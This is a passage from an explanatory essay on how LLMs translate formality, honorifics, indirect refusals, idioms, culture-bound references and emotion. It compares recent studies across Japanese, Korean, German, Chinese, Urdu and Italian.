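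A high formal rate can be appropriate. French customers expect *vous* from a call centre, and the French rate of 95.3 per cent is about what a careful human translator might produce. Italian companies normally say *Lei* to their customers, so the Italian rate of 29.4 per cent looks much too low. To find out where formality does harm, the researchers compared each language's formal rate with the adaptedness of the model's uninstructed translations of similar texts from another benchmark, WMT24++. For social-media posts, translations into languages with more formal defaults scored worse, with a rank correlation of −0.96. The correlation was −0.82 for speech and almost zero (−0.07) for news, where formal language is usually appropriate.

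This fits the idea that formality hurts casual text, but the comparison covers only seven languages. Hindi and Japanese, which are among the more formal ones in chat, also have elaborate honorifics, which give a translator more ways to get the tone wrong. The correlation could therefore be due to that difficulty rather than to formality itself.

Merx and colleagues tested whether the model would choose formal language from a description of the situation. They told it that the sentences came from "a public discussion forum between two people who have just met" and expected formal translations. Only 7.4 per cent of the German translations were formal, along with 2.1 per cent of the Spanish and 2.2 per cent of the Italian, compared with 89.8 per cent of the Hindi and 72.3 per cent of the Japanese. The model could write formal German, and did so 100 per cent of the time when told to directly.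 When the researchers changed the scene to a professional conference, between 77.5 and 100 per cent of the translations were formal, depending on the language.

They conclude that the model has learned different customs for different languages, since Germans, Spaniards and Italians usually address strangers online informally, while Hindi and Japanese speakers show them deference. A comparison with the table supports this. Mentioning strangers raised the formal rate by about 22 points in Hindi and about 35 in Japanese, but barely changed it in German, Spanish and Italian. If the word "strangers" simply made the model more formal, the rate should have risen in all five languages. A user who writes "we've just met" in a request may therefore get formal address in some languages and informal address in others, and each could be right for its language.

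The training text leans one way in French and the other in Italian. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) finds that LLMs' use of honorifics in Hindi and Bengali varies with the social attributes of the person they are writing about. Both patterns partly reflect whose norms a model has learned.

### Korean honorifics

A translator who knows only that a Korean text should be "formal" can still choose the wrong speech level, because the levels differ in politeness as well as formality. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), which describes language data for a banking app's customer service, lists six speech levels for addressing a listener, two of which are falling out of use. It classes the everyday style ending in *-yo* as informal, along with the intimate style, although *-yo* is polite enough for most conversations between adults. The deferential *-seumnida*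 is formal, but so is the plain *-da*, which nobody would use to a customer.

*Investigating the Automatic Translation of Korean Honorifics* (Cihlar, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compared the politeness of Korean translations from several kinds of model, with and without information about the addressee. Dedicated translation systems with the older sequence-to-sequence design produced less polite Korean from the sentence alone and more polite Korean when given the addressee. LLMs tended to become more casual with that information. LLMs with extra training on translation used polite forms more than the general-purpose versions did, whether or not they were given the addressee, and more than people preferred.

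An LLM with no information about the listener seems to default to polite speech. That is reasonable, because *-yo* sounds only a little distant to a friend, but an intimate ending can offend a stranger. Becoming more casual when the listener is known suits a younger brother but not a grandfather, so the direction of the change doesn't show how well the models used the information. The comparison with human preferences is better evidence, and it suggests that extra training on translation made the models' tone worse, perhaps because the translated texts contained too many official documents and too few conversations. A specialised translation model therefore won't necessarily produce Korean with a more natural tone than a general chatbot's.

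Too much politeness can also seem unkind. One Indonesian line in the Haznitrama and Oh dataset tells someone called Zhiya that we cannot change the past. Google Translate's Korean version has the right meaning but ends in *-seumnida*, an ending typical of announcements and news broadcasts. The translation met only 2 of its 23 criteria, and the main complaint was that it was too cold. An automatic metric that compares only the meaning of source and translation put it in the top quarter of its scores.

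All ten systems, including 2026 models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored highest on meaning, lower on purpose and tone, and lowest on social fit. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the criteria and judged the translations, which could have favoured its own, but that wouldn't explain why the other nine systems' scores followed the same order.

### Keeping to one form, and changing it

Even a sensible choice in each sentence can produce a bad text if the choices don't match. Imagine a German call-centre conversation with ten sentences that each contain a word for "you". If software translates them separately, each has a 78 per cent chance of being formal, and the choices are independent, then the chance that all ten match is

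*0.78¹⁰ + 0.22¹⁰ ≈ 0.08*

Only about one conversation in twelve would keep to a single form. The real figure should be higher, because sentences from the same conversation share vocabulary and other cues. An LLM that translates the whole conversation at once is also more likely to stay consistent, because every *Sie* it writes makes the next one more probable. Mixing forms becomes a risk again when software splits a long document into pieces, or when someone translates a series of replies in separate chats.

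The forms of address on the two sides of a conversation also have to fit together. If a model translates a chat between two English colleagues and has one say *du* while the other says *Sie*, German readers will see the one-way pattern that Brown and Gilman described and take one colleague for the other's boss. In Korean, inconsistent honorifics can even obscure who is doing what. Korean speakers often leave out the subject, which is one reason *Discourse Dependency* (2026) treats English–Korean translation as especially dependent on context. When the subject is missing, the honorific *-si-* in the verb may be the best clue that the sentence is about, for example, the speaker's grandfather and not the speaker. A model that uses it in one sentence and drops it in the next can make readers think the subject has changed.

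Current LLMs seem to handle this fairly well when they see enough text. In six-turn conversations, Haznitrama and Oh found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met 94.3 per cent of the criteria for individual turns and 93.1 per cent of those for the whole conversation. NLLB, an older dedicated translation system, met 45.0 and 40.7 per cent. Showing Flash-Lite the earlier turns improved its turn scores by 1.3 to 2.4 points in three of the six language pairs and had no significant effect in the others. The criteria for whole conversations also include, for example, whether the speakers achieved their goals, so inconsistent address accounts for only part of the shortfall.

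A small study at the University of Tokyo found few problems of this kind either. Fong and Hayashi (2026), in *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, translate whole dialogues between English and Japanese. They classed only 7 of the 390 errors in the Japanese translations as "dialogue inconsistency", and none of the 148 in the English translations. Some register errors may be among the 179 Japanese errors they classed as unnatural style, a category that included most of the cultural and conversational problems.

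Perfect consistency isn't always right, because people change their form of address on purpose. Some young Koreans alternate between polite and intimate endings in the same conversation, and a model that made the endings uniform would remove a choice the speaker had made. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) gives a French example from the literary translator Daniel Hahn, taken from a post by Victoria Livingstone. In a text Hahn was translating, one character asks another, *T'es fatigué, toi?* The obvious English translation is "Are you tired?" But English readers would not learn from it that the person addressed is male, which *fatigué* shows, or that the characters, who had spoken more formally earlier in the text, were now using the familiar *t'* and *toi*.

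A human translator can convey a switch from *vous* to *tu* in several ways. One character could use the other's first name for the first time, or ask "You tired?" instead of "Are you tired?" These all depend on noticing the switch. A model that receives only one page of the novel cannot know that the characters said *vous* fifty pages earlier. A model with the whole book has that information, but its English draft contains "you" in both places, so nothing in the draft indicates that a change needs to be shown. Translating into French is harder still, because the English author may never have decided when two lovers would stop saying *vous*, and the model has to choose the moment.

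### Polite grammar, blunt requests

A translation can have all the right pronouns and verb endings and still be rude. The buyer's request to her supplier could become *Kin'yōbi made ni shūsei-go no seikyūsho o okutte kudasai*. Although the grammar is polite and a textbook would translate the last two words as "please send", *-te kudasai* is how a teacher tells a class to open their books, and from a customer to a supplier it sounds like an order. The version in the opening section, which ended in *itadakemasu deshō ka*, leaves the supplier formally free to refuse. A program that checked only for polite verb endings would accept both. One of Merx and colleagues' annotators found a similar problem in a Khmer translation, scoring it 100 for meaning but 50 for adaptedness and commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

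Tenzer and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 five emails designed to bring out this sort of difficulty. In them, an employee asks a supervisor for a deadline extension, declines an event outside working hours, objects to an unrealistic timeline, apologises for sending incorrect data, and thanks the supervisor for approving a proposal. Native speakers of American English at a large technology company wrote the emails as they normally would at work. The model translated each one with three prompts. One asked only for a Japanese translation. Another explained that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite, natural tone. The longest added a paragraph on Japanese business etiquette, covering titles, set phrases, honorifics and indirectness.

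Fifty native Japanese speakers, recruited online, read all 15 translations in random order without seeing the English. They used seven-point scales to rate how appropriate the politeness, directness and formality were, and how willing they would be to go along with the email.

| Prompt | How the supervisor is addressed | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | First name with *-san* or *-sama* | 5.52 | 5.41 |
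| With the reader described | Surname with *-san* or *-sama* | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| With etiquette explained | Surname with job title | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts made the emails seem significantly more appropriate than the plain request did. Only the longest significantly increased willingness to comply, and it wasn't significantly better than the middle one on either measure. A single sentence about the reader therefore seems to provide much of the benefit.

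However, the largest improvement was only 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, and the plain translations had already scored 5.52. Tenzer and colleagues describe the plain prompt's adaptation to Japanese norms as superficial, but with that prompt the model still removed almost all the "I"s and "you"s, as Japanese requires, and added honorific constructions to soften requests. By comparison, in Lim and colleagues' 2022 experiment, willingness to grant a request was 0.77 points lower for machine-translated emails than for those by native speakers. The studies differ in question and language, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a modern LLM's default tone puts a writer at less of a disadvantage than Bing's did. Five emails and one translation per prompt are also too few to support a general estimate.

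A more serious problem is that the readers couldn't tell whether the translations were faithful. In the English request for an extension, the employee explains that a dashboard is out of date and that the colleague who owns it has promised to update it within 24 hours. She apologises for any inconvenience and says she will learn the update schedule. With the etiquette prompt, GPT-4.5 added *watashi no kakunin-busoku*, "my failure to check properly", although the employee had not said that she failed to check anything. Tenzer and colleagues count this kind of self-deprecation as a successful adaptation to Japanese norms, and a Japanese supervisor might well find it pleasantly modest. But unlike the formulaic apology in the Japanese invoice email, which admitted nothing in particular, this phrase names a specific lapse that could come up in her next performance review.

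The model was in a sense following its instructions, because the etiquette prompt described Japan as "high-context, high power-distance, and collectivist" and described subordinates as apologising more often. The prompt shows why House wanted translators to base cultural adjustments on research. It combines useful facts, such as the use of job titles, with a generalisation about national character, and the model applied both to an employee who might not have wanted to sound humble.

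### Dialogue between Japanese and English

Fong and Hayashi had less success with similar instructions. Using one set of casual chats and one of business conversations, they added instructions to keep the dialogue coherent, to treat it as colloquial or business language, and to suit a Japanese or North American audience. Some translations improved, but the improvements didn't carry over from one turn to the next. For business conversations into Japanese, adding the formality or culture instruction to the coherence instruction reduced the share of usable outputs from 88 to 72 per cent, because more were incomplete, untranslated or in the wrong script.

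They examined the dialogues with the best and worst automatic scores by hand. Only about a third of the turns were acceptable. Unnatural style accounted for 46 per cent of the errors in Japanese and 26 per cent in English. Different prompts changed the number of errors but hardly changed the mix of error types, so instructions about culture didn't specifically reduce cultural mistakes. In one casual dialogue, "Oh cool, do you speak Japanese then?" became *Ō sugoi nihongo ga hanasu koto ga dekiru ne*, which is clumsy and turns the question into a remark. The researchers suggest *Hē, suteki, jā, nihongo ga hanaseru no?* When translating into English, the model reduced several Japanese listening responses, including *hai*, *ē*, *sō desu ne* and *naruhodo*, to a monotonous "yeah", which makes a thoughtful *naruhodo* ("I see") sound inattentive.

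Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than the LLMs most people use now, which probably explains much of the difference from the GPT-4.5 results. The clumsy Japanese is an especially poor guide to current models. But one of the study's successes raises a question that would also apply to a better model. A speaker in a business dialogue uses a humble verb to answer *Hai, sono yō ni omotte orimasu* (literally "Yes, I think so"). Most of the prompts produced "Yes, I do", while all the instructions together produced "Yes, I believe I do", which Fong and Hayashi consider a good balance of humility and directness.

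It may be a good balance for an office. But English has no humble verb, so the model expressed humility with a phrase that can also express doubt. In Berk-Seligson's courtroom experiments, jurors thought less of witnesses whose interpreters hedged. If the same speaker were confirming a date in a contract dispute, "Yes, I do" would be less deferential than the Japanese but closer to it in certainty. "Yes, I do, sir" might preserve both the deference and the certainty but sound old-fashioned.

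### Hedging instead of warmth

The habit of expressing politeness through hedges may come partly from the models themselves. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) examines how people and LLMs give feedback in English. In each scenario, someone has given a performance, such as playing the piano, and the speaker privately rates it from zero to three hearts. The speaker wants to be informative, kind, or both, or has no stated goal.

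In the first experiment, people and models chose from eight answers that combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The larger models' choices matched people's fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.75 for GPT-4o. The correlation for the small Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.11. When the goal was to be honest and kind, both people and the best-fitting open model said that a poor performance "wasn't terrible". When the goal was only to inform, people often said that it "was bad", but models sometimes kept the softer wording. With no stated goal, most models' answers seemed to balance honesty and kindness, whereas GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when told to be informative.

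The second experiment let everyone answer freely. Zhao and Hawkins found that the "wasn't terrible" device was rare outside multiple choice, appearing in only 35 of the 527 answers that described the performance with an adjective. Human judges preferred the models' answers to the human ones in 66 per cent of comparisons. Yet the models relied too heavily on negative politeness, such as hedges and indirect phrases, even where people would show warmth. Zhao and Hawkins contrast "I am somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal" with a version that begins "I love your creativity here". Someone who receives the hedged version can't tell whether the speaker dislikes the idea or always talks like that.

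The judges' preference is a reason not to treat hedging as simply a defect. But they were judging feedback, where a cautious answer does little harm, the models were from 2024, and the study involved no translation. A source text limits what a translator can say, so a model may hedge less when it translates than when it writes freely. If some of the hedging does carry over, it would affect friendly messages as well as difficult ones. A model that turned "Shall we get this invoice sorted by Friday?" into "Would it perhaps be possible to correct the invoice by Friday?" would make the request more deferential and less friendly.

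### When a refusal sounds like a yes

Hedging is most dangerous in a refusal. The Korean email to the supplier in the opening section said that the invoice was "difficult to accept". A Korean accountant would probably understand this as a no, but an English reader of a literal translation might take it as an invitation to negotiate. Japanese companies have a similar well-known formula, *kentō sasete itadakimasu* ("allow us to consider it"), which often means they have already decided against it.

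Tenzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Japanese employee who is asked "Will the report be ready by 5 p.m.?" and answers *kanō desu*, "It is possible". In their example the employee is signalling hesitation, but an American who reads the translation expects the report at five. *Kanō desu* can also be a straightforward yes, so it is not the clearest example. But this ambiguity makes the translator's job harder, since the phrase may need different translations depending on how the employee usually talks and whether the report is already late.

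A model can create the same misunderstanding from a clear English sentence. Suppose it translates the buyer's "I'm afraid I can't accept this" into German as *Ich bin nicht sicher, ob wir das in dieser Form akzeptieren könnten* ("I'm not sure whether we could accept this in its present form"). The translation is courteous and grammatical, but the supplier could reasonably conclude that the buyer hasn't made up her mind. The ordinary *Das kann ich leider nicht akzeptieren* is just as polite and is clearly a refusal.

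Translating Japanese into English is harder, because the speaker may have wanted to avoid an explicit refusal. "No, we can't" states what she deliberately left unsaid, but "We will consider it" leaves the other company waiting for an answer. "I'm afraid that would be difficult for us" is a reasonable compromise, since most English speakers will understand it as a refusal and the speaker can still change her mind. A translator who isn't sure whether she meant to refuse should ask her, and a model that can't ask should at least flag the doubt. An unnecessarily blunt request loses the buyer some goodwill, but the supplier still knows what she wants. If he mistakes her refusal for consent, he will wait for a payment she never agreed to make.

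## Idioms and culture-bound references

An *idiom* is an expression whose meaning doesn't follow from its words. Someone who knows only the words "kick" and "bucket" can't guess that "kick the bucket" means "die". A culture-bound reference can be hard to understand even when its words are clear, because it refers to a food, a custom or a historical figure that readers of the translation don't know.

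A translator can render an idiom or culture-bound reference literally, replace it with something familiar to the reader, paraphrase its meaning, keep the original and explain it, or leave it out.

### A proverb about porridge

The eighteenth-century Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* contains the proverb *Qiǎo xífu zuò bu chū méi mǐ de zhōu lái*, "even a clever wife can't make porridge without rice." *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026) used it to compare AI translations into Japanese. A Chinese supplier might also use the proverb in a business email, to answer a buyer who asks him to ship early but hasn't paid the deposit he needs to buy steel.

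| Option | English version | What it keeps | What it loses or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal rendering | Even a clever wife can't make porridge without rice. | Meaning, image, some humour | Loses the familiarity of a common saying |
| Equivalent | You can't make bricks without straw. | Meaning, proverbial tone | Loses the skilled cook; adds a biblical story about forced labour |
| Paraphrase | However good we are, we can't work without materials. | Meaning | Loses the image and the humour |
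| Original with explanation | As we say in China, even a clever wife can't make porridge without rice. We need the deposit to buy the steel. | Meaning, image, the fact that it is a proverb | Loses brevity; draws attention to his being foreign |
| Omission | We can't ship early without the deposit. | The practical point | Loses the image, the humour and the tact |

The proverb compares the supplier to a good cook and blames the missing rice, so he can ask for money without accusing anyone. The literal version keeps this effect because the image is clear without explanation. The paraphrase sounds a little boastful, and leaving the proverb out makes the request a plain demand. Most English speakers hear "bricks without straw" as a harmless stock phrase, but a buyer who remembers Exodus, where Pharaoh withholds the straw and punishes the Israelites for falling behind, may notice that the supplier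 has cast her as Pharaoh. These are guesses about how a buyer would react. Wang and Di's evaluators rated accuracy, fluency, cultural fit and readability, but not whether a translation would persuade a buyer to pay the deposit.

### A hundred longevity peaches

In the same novel, an uncle's household sends the young hero, Baoyu, birthday presents that include a hundred *shòutáo*, literally "longevity peaches". These are wheat-flour buns shaped like peaches, which symbolise long life in China. The gift honours Baoyu and shows how closely tied the two families are.

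"A hundred longevity peaches" keeps the good wishes, but English readers will think the uncle sent fruit. "A hundred birthday cakes" makes the occasion clear, but it loses the wish for long life and makes a dignified present comic, because one cake is enough for an English party. "A hundred peach-shaped buns" is accurate but leaves readers wondering why anyone would send them. "A hundred *shòutáo*, peach-shaped buns that wish him a long life" keeps almost everything but slows down the list of presents. "The usual birthday food" keeps the list moving, but readers can't tell how generous the uncle was. Ito Sohei, whose Japanese version Wang and Di used as their human reference, kept the term and added a short explanation in brackets.

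A literal translation works better for the porridge than for the longevity peaches, because readers can see why a cook needs rice but can't tell from the name that the peaches are made of flour.

### What models do without instructions

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how models translate by default. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues found that models stay close to the source when given no instructions, while Wang and Di found that models prefer domestication.

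Earlier tests of cultural translation mostly used recipes, proverbs, poems or Wikipedia articles, each of which contains a narrow range of references. Yuan and colleagues took 1,470 sentences from well-known novels, including *The Great Gatsby*, *Anna Karenina* and *Don Quixote*, covering 12 translation directions between English, Spanish, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. Models translated them with three prompts. The default prompt asked only for a translation. A "communicative" prompt asked for natural, culturally appropriate language and allowed rewording, and a "semantic" prompt asked the model to stay close to the source wording and avoid unnecessary adaptation. (The terms come from the translation theorist Peter Newmark and roughly match Nida's dynamic and formal equivalence.) The researchers then compared each default translation with the other two using cosine similarity, which measures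 how alike texts are after converting them to lists of numbers. For most models the default was closer to the semantic version, and this held across different randomness settings.

Wang and Di took 500 passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, chosen for their cultural content, and had eight models translate them into Japanese. Sixteen Chinese and Japanese students and professors scored these translations and Ito's human translation out of five, without knowing which were human. The models averaged 3.64 overall, and Ito's translation averaged 4.27. Wang and Di also classified how each translation handled the cultural content. Every model used either pure domestication or pure foreignization more than 80 per cent of the time, and domestication was clearly more common.

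One example is *xiāng bōbo*, which literally means a fragrant steamed bun but can also mean a person everyone wants. Ito wrote "piping-hot bun" and added "meaning a popular person" in brackets. None of the eight models kept the image of the bun. Some wrote *ninkimono* ("popular person"), and two used *hippari-dako*, which means someone in great demand. People usually trace that idiom to an octopus stretched out to dry.

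The studies' results probably differ mostly because they measured different things. Wang and Di looked at how each translation handled the cultural item and counted a plain paraphrase as domestication. Yuan and colleagues compared whole translations, in which one idiom may be a few words out of thirty. Suppose a model's default English for the bun sentence is "He's popular again, and nobody can get hold of him." With the semantic prompt it might write "He has become popular again; no one can get hold of him", and with the communicative prompt "Everyone wants a piece of him these days." The default is closer to the semantic version, but none of the three mentions the bun.

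The scores in the novel study support this explanation. An LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, rated each translation from 1 to 7 on several qualities. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the communicative prompt raised naturalness from 4.61 to 4.94 and lowered fidelity from 5.10 to 4.94. But the score for adapting cultural items rose only from 5.17 to 5.19, so the prompt seems to have changed the sentences around those items more than the items themselves. The comparison is also slightly biased toward the semantic version. A sentence can be reworded in more ways than it can be translated closely, so a plain translation would tend to resemble the semantic version even if the model had no preference.

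The language pair may matter too. Japanese has borrowed heavily from Chinese and also has many proverbs of its own, so a model translating between them can often use an existing equivalent. Yuan and colleagues included 137 Chinese sentences for translation into Japanese. Applying Wang and Di's categories to those sentences would be a good way to separate the effect of the language pair from that of the measure. The choice of text is a weaker explanation because both studies used novels, although Wang and Di's passages are denser with allusions.

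A third study suggests that models can follow the source's grammar even when they replace its images. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, trained a classifier to tell original English paragraphs from translated ones by the order of their parts of speech. It mistook 27.5 per cent of human translators' paragraphs for original English, compared with 21.4 per cent from Google Translate and 15.3 per cent from TranslateGemma, a small translation model from Google. The original English came from novels published between 1800 and 1930, so older human translations may have had an advantage because of their period style. But if the pattern holds for larger models, a typical AI translation would combine foreign-sounding sentences with familiar idioms, a poor result for anyone who wanted to preserve the source culture.

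### Does reasoning make a difference?

Wang and Di also report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, domesticated more than the others. The evidence for this is weaker than for the general preference, because they compared four models of each kind from several companies, and their paper lists Gemini-2.5-Flash as non-reasoning in one place and reasoning in another. The reasoning models didn't translate better overall, averaging 3.62 against 3.66 for the others.

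Yuan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same five models. Reasoning raised the models' overall scores by 0.09 to 0.18 points out of 7. Fidelity gained most and naturalness least, which suggests that reasoning does not mainly make translations more domesticated. A model could still use the extra steps to work out what an idiom means and then replace it with a local proverb, which would improve accuracy but lose the original image.

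### How often models get idioms wrong

Yang, Dou and colleagues provide the clearest error rates in *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025). They collected Chinese texts from news sites, the wider web, Wikipedia and social media, and had nine systems translate 100 texts each into English. Three native Chinese speakers fluent in English checked every idiom and found errors in 452 of the 900 translations. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, made errors in 28 per cent of cases. GPT-4 and GPT-4o got more than 80 per cent of idioms right in news, but only about half on the web and 60 per cent on social media.

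These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would have seen, because the researchers deliberately included as many rare idioms as common ones. Each system's result on each kind of text is also based on only 25 examples. Across all nine systems, outright mistranslations were the most common error (128), followed by partial translations (105), literal translations (90) and omitted idioms (74). In one case, a Chinese reporter joked that a plane had carried a snake as an "uninvited guest". The English version left out the idiom and read "four other passengers on board, including the snake".

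*Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (Khan and Akter, 2025) tested seven LLMs and several dedicated translation systems on 4,000 Urdu sentences. Half were in the usual Perso-Arabic script, and half were the same sentences in Roman letters, which many people use for texting. Translations were scored with XCOMET, an automatic quality measure that runs from 0 to 1 and does not show the percentage of idioms translated correctly. Google's Gemini-3 scored 0.77 on the Perso-Arabic sentences, and Google Translate scored 0.64. Both did worse on Romanized Urdu, which has no standard spelling, scoring 0.70 and 0.56.

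The prompt also mattered. In the usual script, a plain request to translate averaged 0.66, and a request to use natural expressions and preserve the cultural meaning averaged 0.72. With Roman letters, the same change added only 0.01. Ten sample translations helped more, raising the score to 0.81 in a separate comparison. GPT-5 drafted the sentences and their reference translations before people corrected them, which may favour models that write like it.

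In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer models understand idioms, but not how well they translate them. For each idiom in context, a model chose between the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers. When speakers of Chinese, Japanese or Russian used an idiom figuratively, GPT-5.2 was right 97.0 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.6 per cent. In 12 languages with much less training text, including Yoruba, Tamil and Kazakh, they scored 86.7 and 94.8 per cent. So the leading models now recognise most common idioms, and failure to understand an idiom is a less likely cause of bad translations than it was for GPT-4.

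The same models did badly when the words were meant literally. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 recognised only 35.2 per cent of literal uses and Gemini 2.5 Pro 40.2 per cent. This is partly because some of the answer options didn't fit their sentences well, especially in Japanese. But people who took a sample of the test in nine languages averaged 94 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the better of the two models in each language, so the questions were mostly answerable. A model that mistakes literal phrases for idioms could tell a doctor that a patient had died when he had only kicked a bucket.

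A model that can identify an idiom's meaning may still translate it badly. Yuan and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about the cultural items in their sentences. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 5.11 out of 7 for conveying an item's meaning when it had answered correctly, and 4.52 when it hadn't. Yet some translations scored poorly even after a correct answer, which Yuan and colleagues call the knowledge-application gap. Khan and Akter give an example from Gemini-3, in which an Urdu speaker says that a woman's hands and feet "swelled" at sudden news, meaning that she panicked. Asked only to translate, the model wrote "Her hands and feet swelled up." When the prompt asked for an English idiom, it wrote "She completely freaked out", so it could evidently interpret the idiom. This is a single example, and the model's settings allowed its answers to vary, but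 a user who asked only for a translation couldn't have known that a better one was available.

### Typical errors

The swollen hands show the most familiar error, translating an idiom word for word. The same error can also affect a small part of a phrase. In *Dream of the Red Chamber*, people behind a window are "praising three and lauding four", where the numbers only add emphasis. DeepSeek-v3 had them praising three people and commending four. One advantage of literal translation is that readers often notice something is wrong. Anyone who reads that a salary is "cumin in a camel's mouth", an Urdu idiom for a tiny amount, will at least suspect a figure of speech.

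A wrong equivalent is harder to detect because it reads well. For the porridge proverb, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote a Japanese sentence meaning that nobody can do business without capital. DeepSeek-r1 chose a real proverb, *nai sode wa furenu* ("you can't wave sleeves you don't have"), which Wang and Di accept as having the same function. The proverb may work in the novel, but Japanese speakers typically use it when they have no money to give, so in the supplier's email it could suggest that he was broke and make the buyer even less willing to send a deposit. Measurements carry the same risk. Yuan and colleagues use the example of a man who walks ten *li*, about five kilometres, which a translator would more than triple by writing "ten miles".

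Sometimes the equivalent has roughly the right meaning but belongs to the wrong place. Yuan and colleagues contrast "She is playing the pipa", a Chinese lute, with "She is picking at her banjo". Both are stringed instruments, but the banjo moves the scene to the American South. This matters more when readers still strongly associate the expression with its origins. The Chinese equivalent of "speak of the devil" is "speak of Cao Cao, and Cao Cao arrives", after a warlord who died in 220. The English version works in a scene set in a modern office, where nobody will think of Satan, but would be absurd in a historical novel with Cao Cao as a character.

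Researchers disagree on whether a translator should keep an idiom's original image or replace it with one familiar to the new audience. Khan and Akter's evaluators gave "cumin in a camel's mouth", a literal translation of an Urdu idiom, 1 out of 5 for cultural equivalence because it made no attempt at an English metaphor. The reference translation was "a drop in the ocean". Wang and Di criticise models for this kind of substitution because it removes the source culture's image. Training a model to do well on the Urdu test would therefore teach it habits that Wang and Di would criticise.

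### One model, many readers

The case for domestication is strongest in everyday messages. A buyer reading an email wants to know whether her order will ship and has little use for a note on Chinese proverbs. Foreign images can also make an ordinary speaker seem quaint. A Pakistani accountant who says "cumin in a camel's mouth" is using a stock phrase, but a literal English translation makes him sound like a character in a folk tale. A more natural translation isn't necessarily much less accurate. Griebel and Underwood found that paragraphs that read more like original English scored slightly lower for faithfulness, but the correlation was only −0.09 in paragraphs of under 100 words and −0.02 in longer ones. However, they measured faithfulness automatically, and their measure may not detect the loss of an image.

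However, a model makes the same choices across a vast number of texts. When one translator replaces a bun with "popular person", readers can still find the bun in another translation of the novel, but all eight of Wang and Di's models removed it. If most people read Chinese through models that do this, they will rarely meet a Chinese image and may conclude that Chinese speakers use the same images as everyone else. Venuti made this complaint about Anglo-American publishers, who at least decide book by book.

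Domestication also requires the translator to know who the reader is. Wang and Di's evaluators all had a serious interest in Chinese and Japanese, but the Chinese evaluators cared more about faithfulness to the source culture, while the Japanese evaluators cared more about what suited Japanese readers. Students and professors also differed, and no single default could have satisfied both groups. The students gave Ito's translation only 3.70 out of 5 for readability, lower than they gave some of the models, while the professors gave it 4.52. In interviews, the professors said that an old novel should sound like one, even if that made it harder to read.

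An LLM can avoid some of this conflict by producing a second version or adding an explanation with almost no extra work, but many prompts prevent this. Yuan and colleagues, in their default prompt, and Khan and Akter, in their plain request, both told the model to give no explanation, which rules out the separate notes a human translator might add. When a model has no information about the reader, it would do better to keep an image that is clear without explanation, such as the porridge, and paraphrase one that isn't. A paraphrase loses some colour, but it doesn't add a cultural reference such as Pharaoh or a banjo. Substituting a local proverb is the riskiest default because it requires a guess about which proverbs are local. English is also the working language of many people who didn't grow up with the Bible or baseball. If the supplier's buyer is in Singapore, she may already know the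 porridge proverb but need a footnote for "bricks without straw".

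## Emotion, coarse language and contested political terms

The proverb about porridge softened a supplier's demand for money. Other words express anger, contempt or a political position, and a translator can change these too without getting a fact wrong. Suppose a witness tells a foreign reporter, "That bastard terrorist was laughing while my brother lay there bleeding." A translation that says "The militant laughed while my brother lay injured" describes the same event. But it leaves out her rage and her insult and replaces "terrorist" with a more neutral word, so readers would picture a calmer witness with different politics.

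### Emotion in a novel

Researchers often measure the emotion in a translation with an emotion lexicon, a list that links words to feelings such as fear or joy. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) uses one to compare six Italian versions of 121 short segments from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* with the published human translation. Three of the versions are by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a model from the French company Mistral, and the other three are the same translations after professional literary translators edited them.

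The lexicon grew out of a survey in which Italians named five words for each of eight emotions. It scores other words by how closely they resemble the words people named. The *intensity* of a sentence is

*I = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₈) / 8*

where each *E* is the average score, for one emotion, of all the words in the sentence that the lexicon contains. Because the formula averages over all eight emotions, a translation could turn terror into joy and keep the same intensity.

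GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used almost as many emotional words as the human translator (718 and 717, against 738). Mistral used only 636, but its translation was also shorter. Emotional words made up between 31.4 per cent (Mistral) and 33.3 per cent (the human translator) of each translation, so none of the models made the text much less emotional.

The versions differed most in the most emotional sentences. Castaldo and colleagues took the twenty sentences with the highest emotional intensity in the human translation and counted each of these peaks as preserved in another version if that version's score was within one standard deviation of the human one.

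| Model | Peaks preserved, out of 20 | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral | 6 | 4 |

The paper also gives these results as percentages, from 38 to 46 per cent for the unedited versions, but those figures would fit a total of thirteen sentences, not twenty.

The method probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers chose these sentences because the human translator had used unusually emotive words in them, so almost any other translation, including one by a second human, would look calmer. They had no second human translation to check this against. They also didn't score Atwood's English, so the human translator may have added some of the "lost" peaks.

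Editing raised GPT-4's overall intensity sharply but restored only one more peak, and Mistral's edited version preserved fewer peaks than the raw one. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that editors made many small changes to GPT-4's fluent text without reworking the strongest sentences, and that correcting Mistral's errors left them little attention for style. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on differences of one to three sentences.

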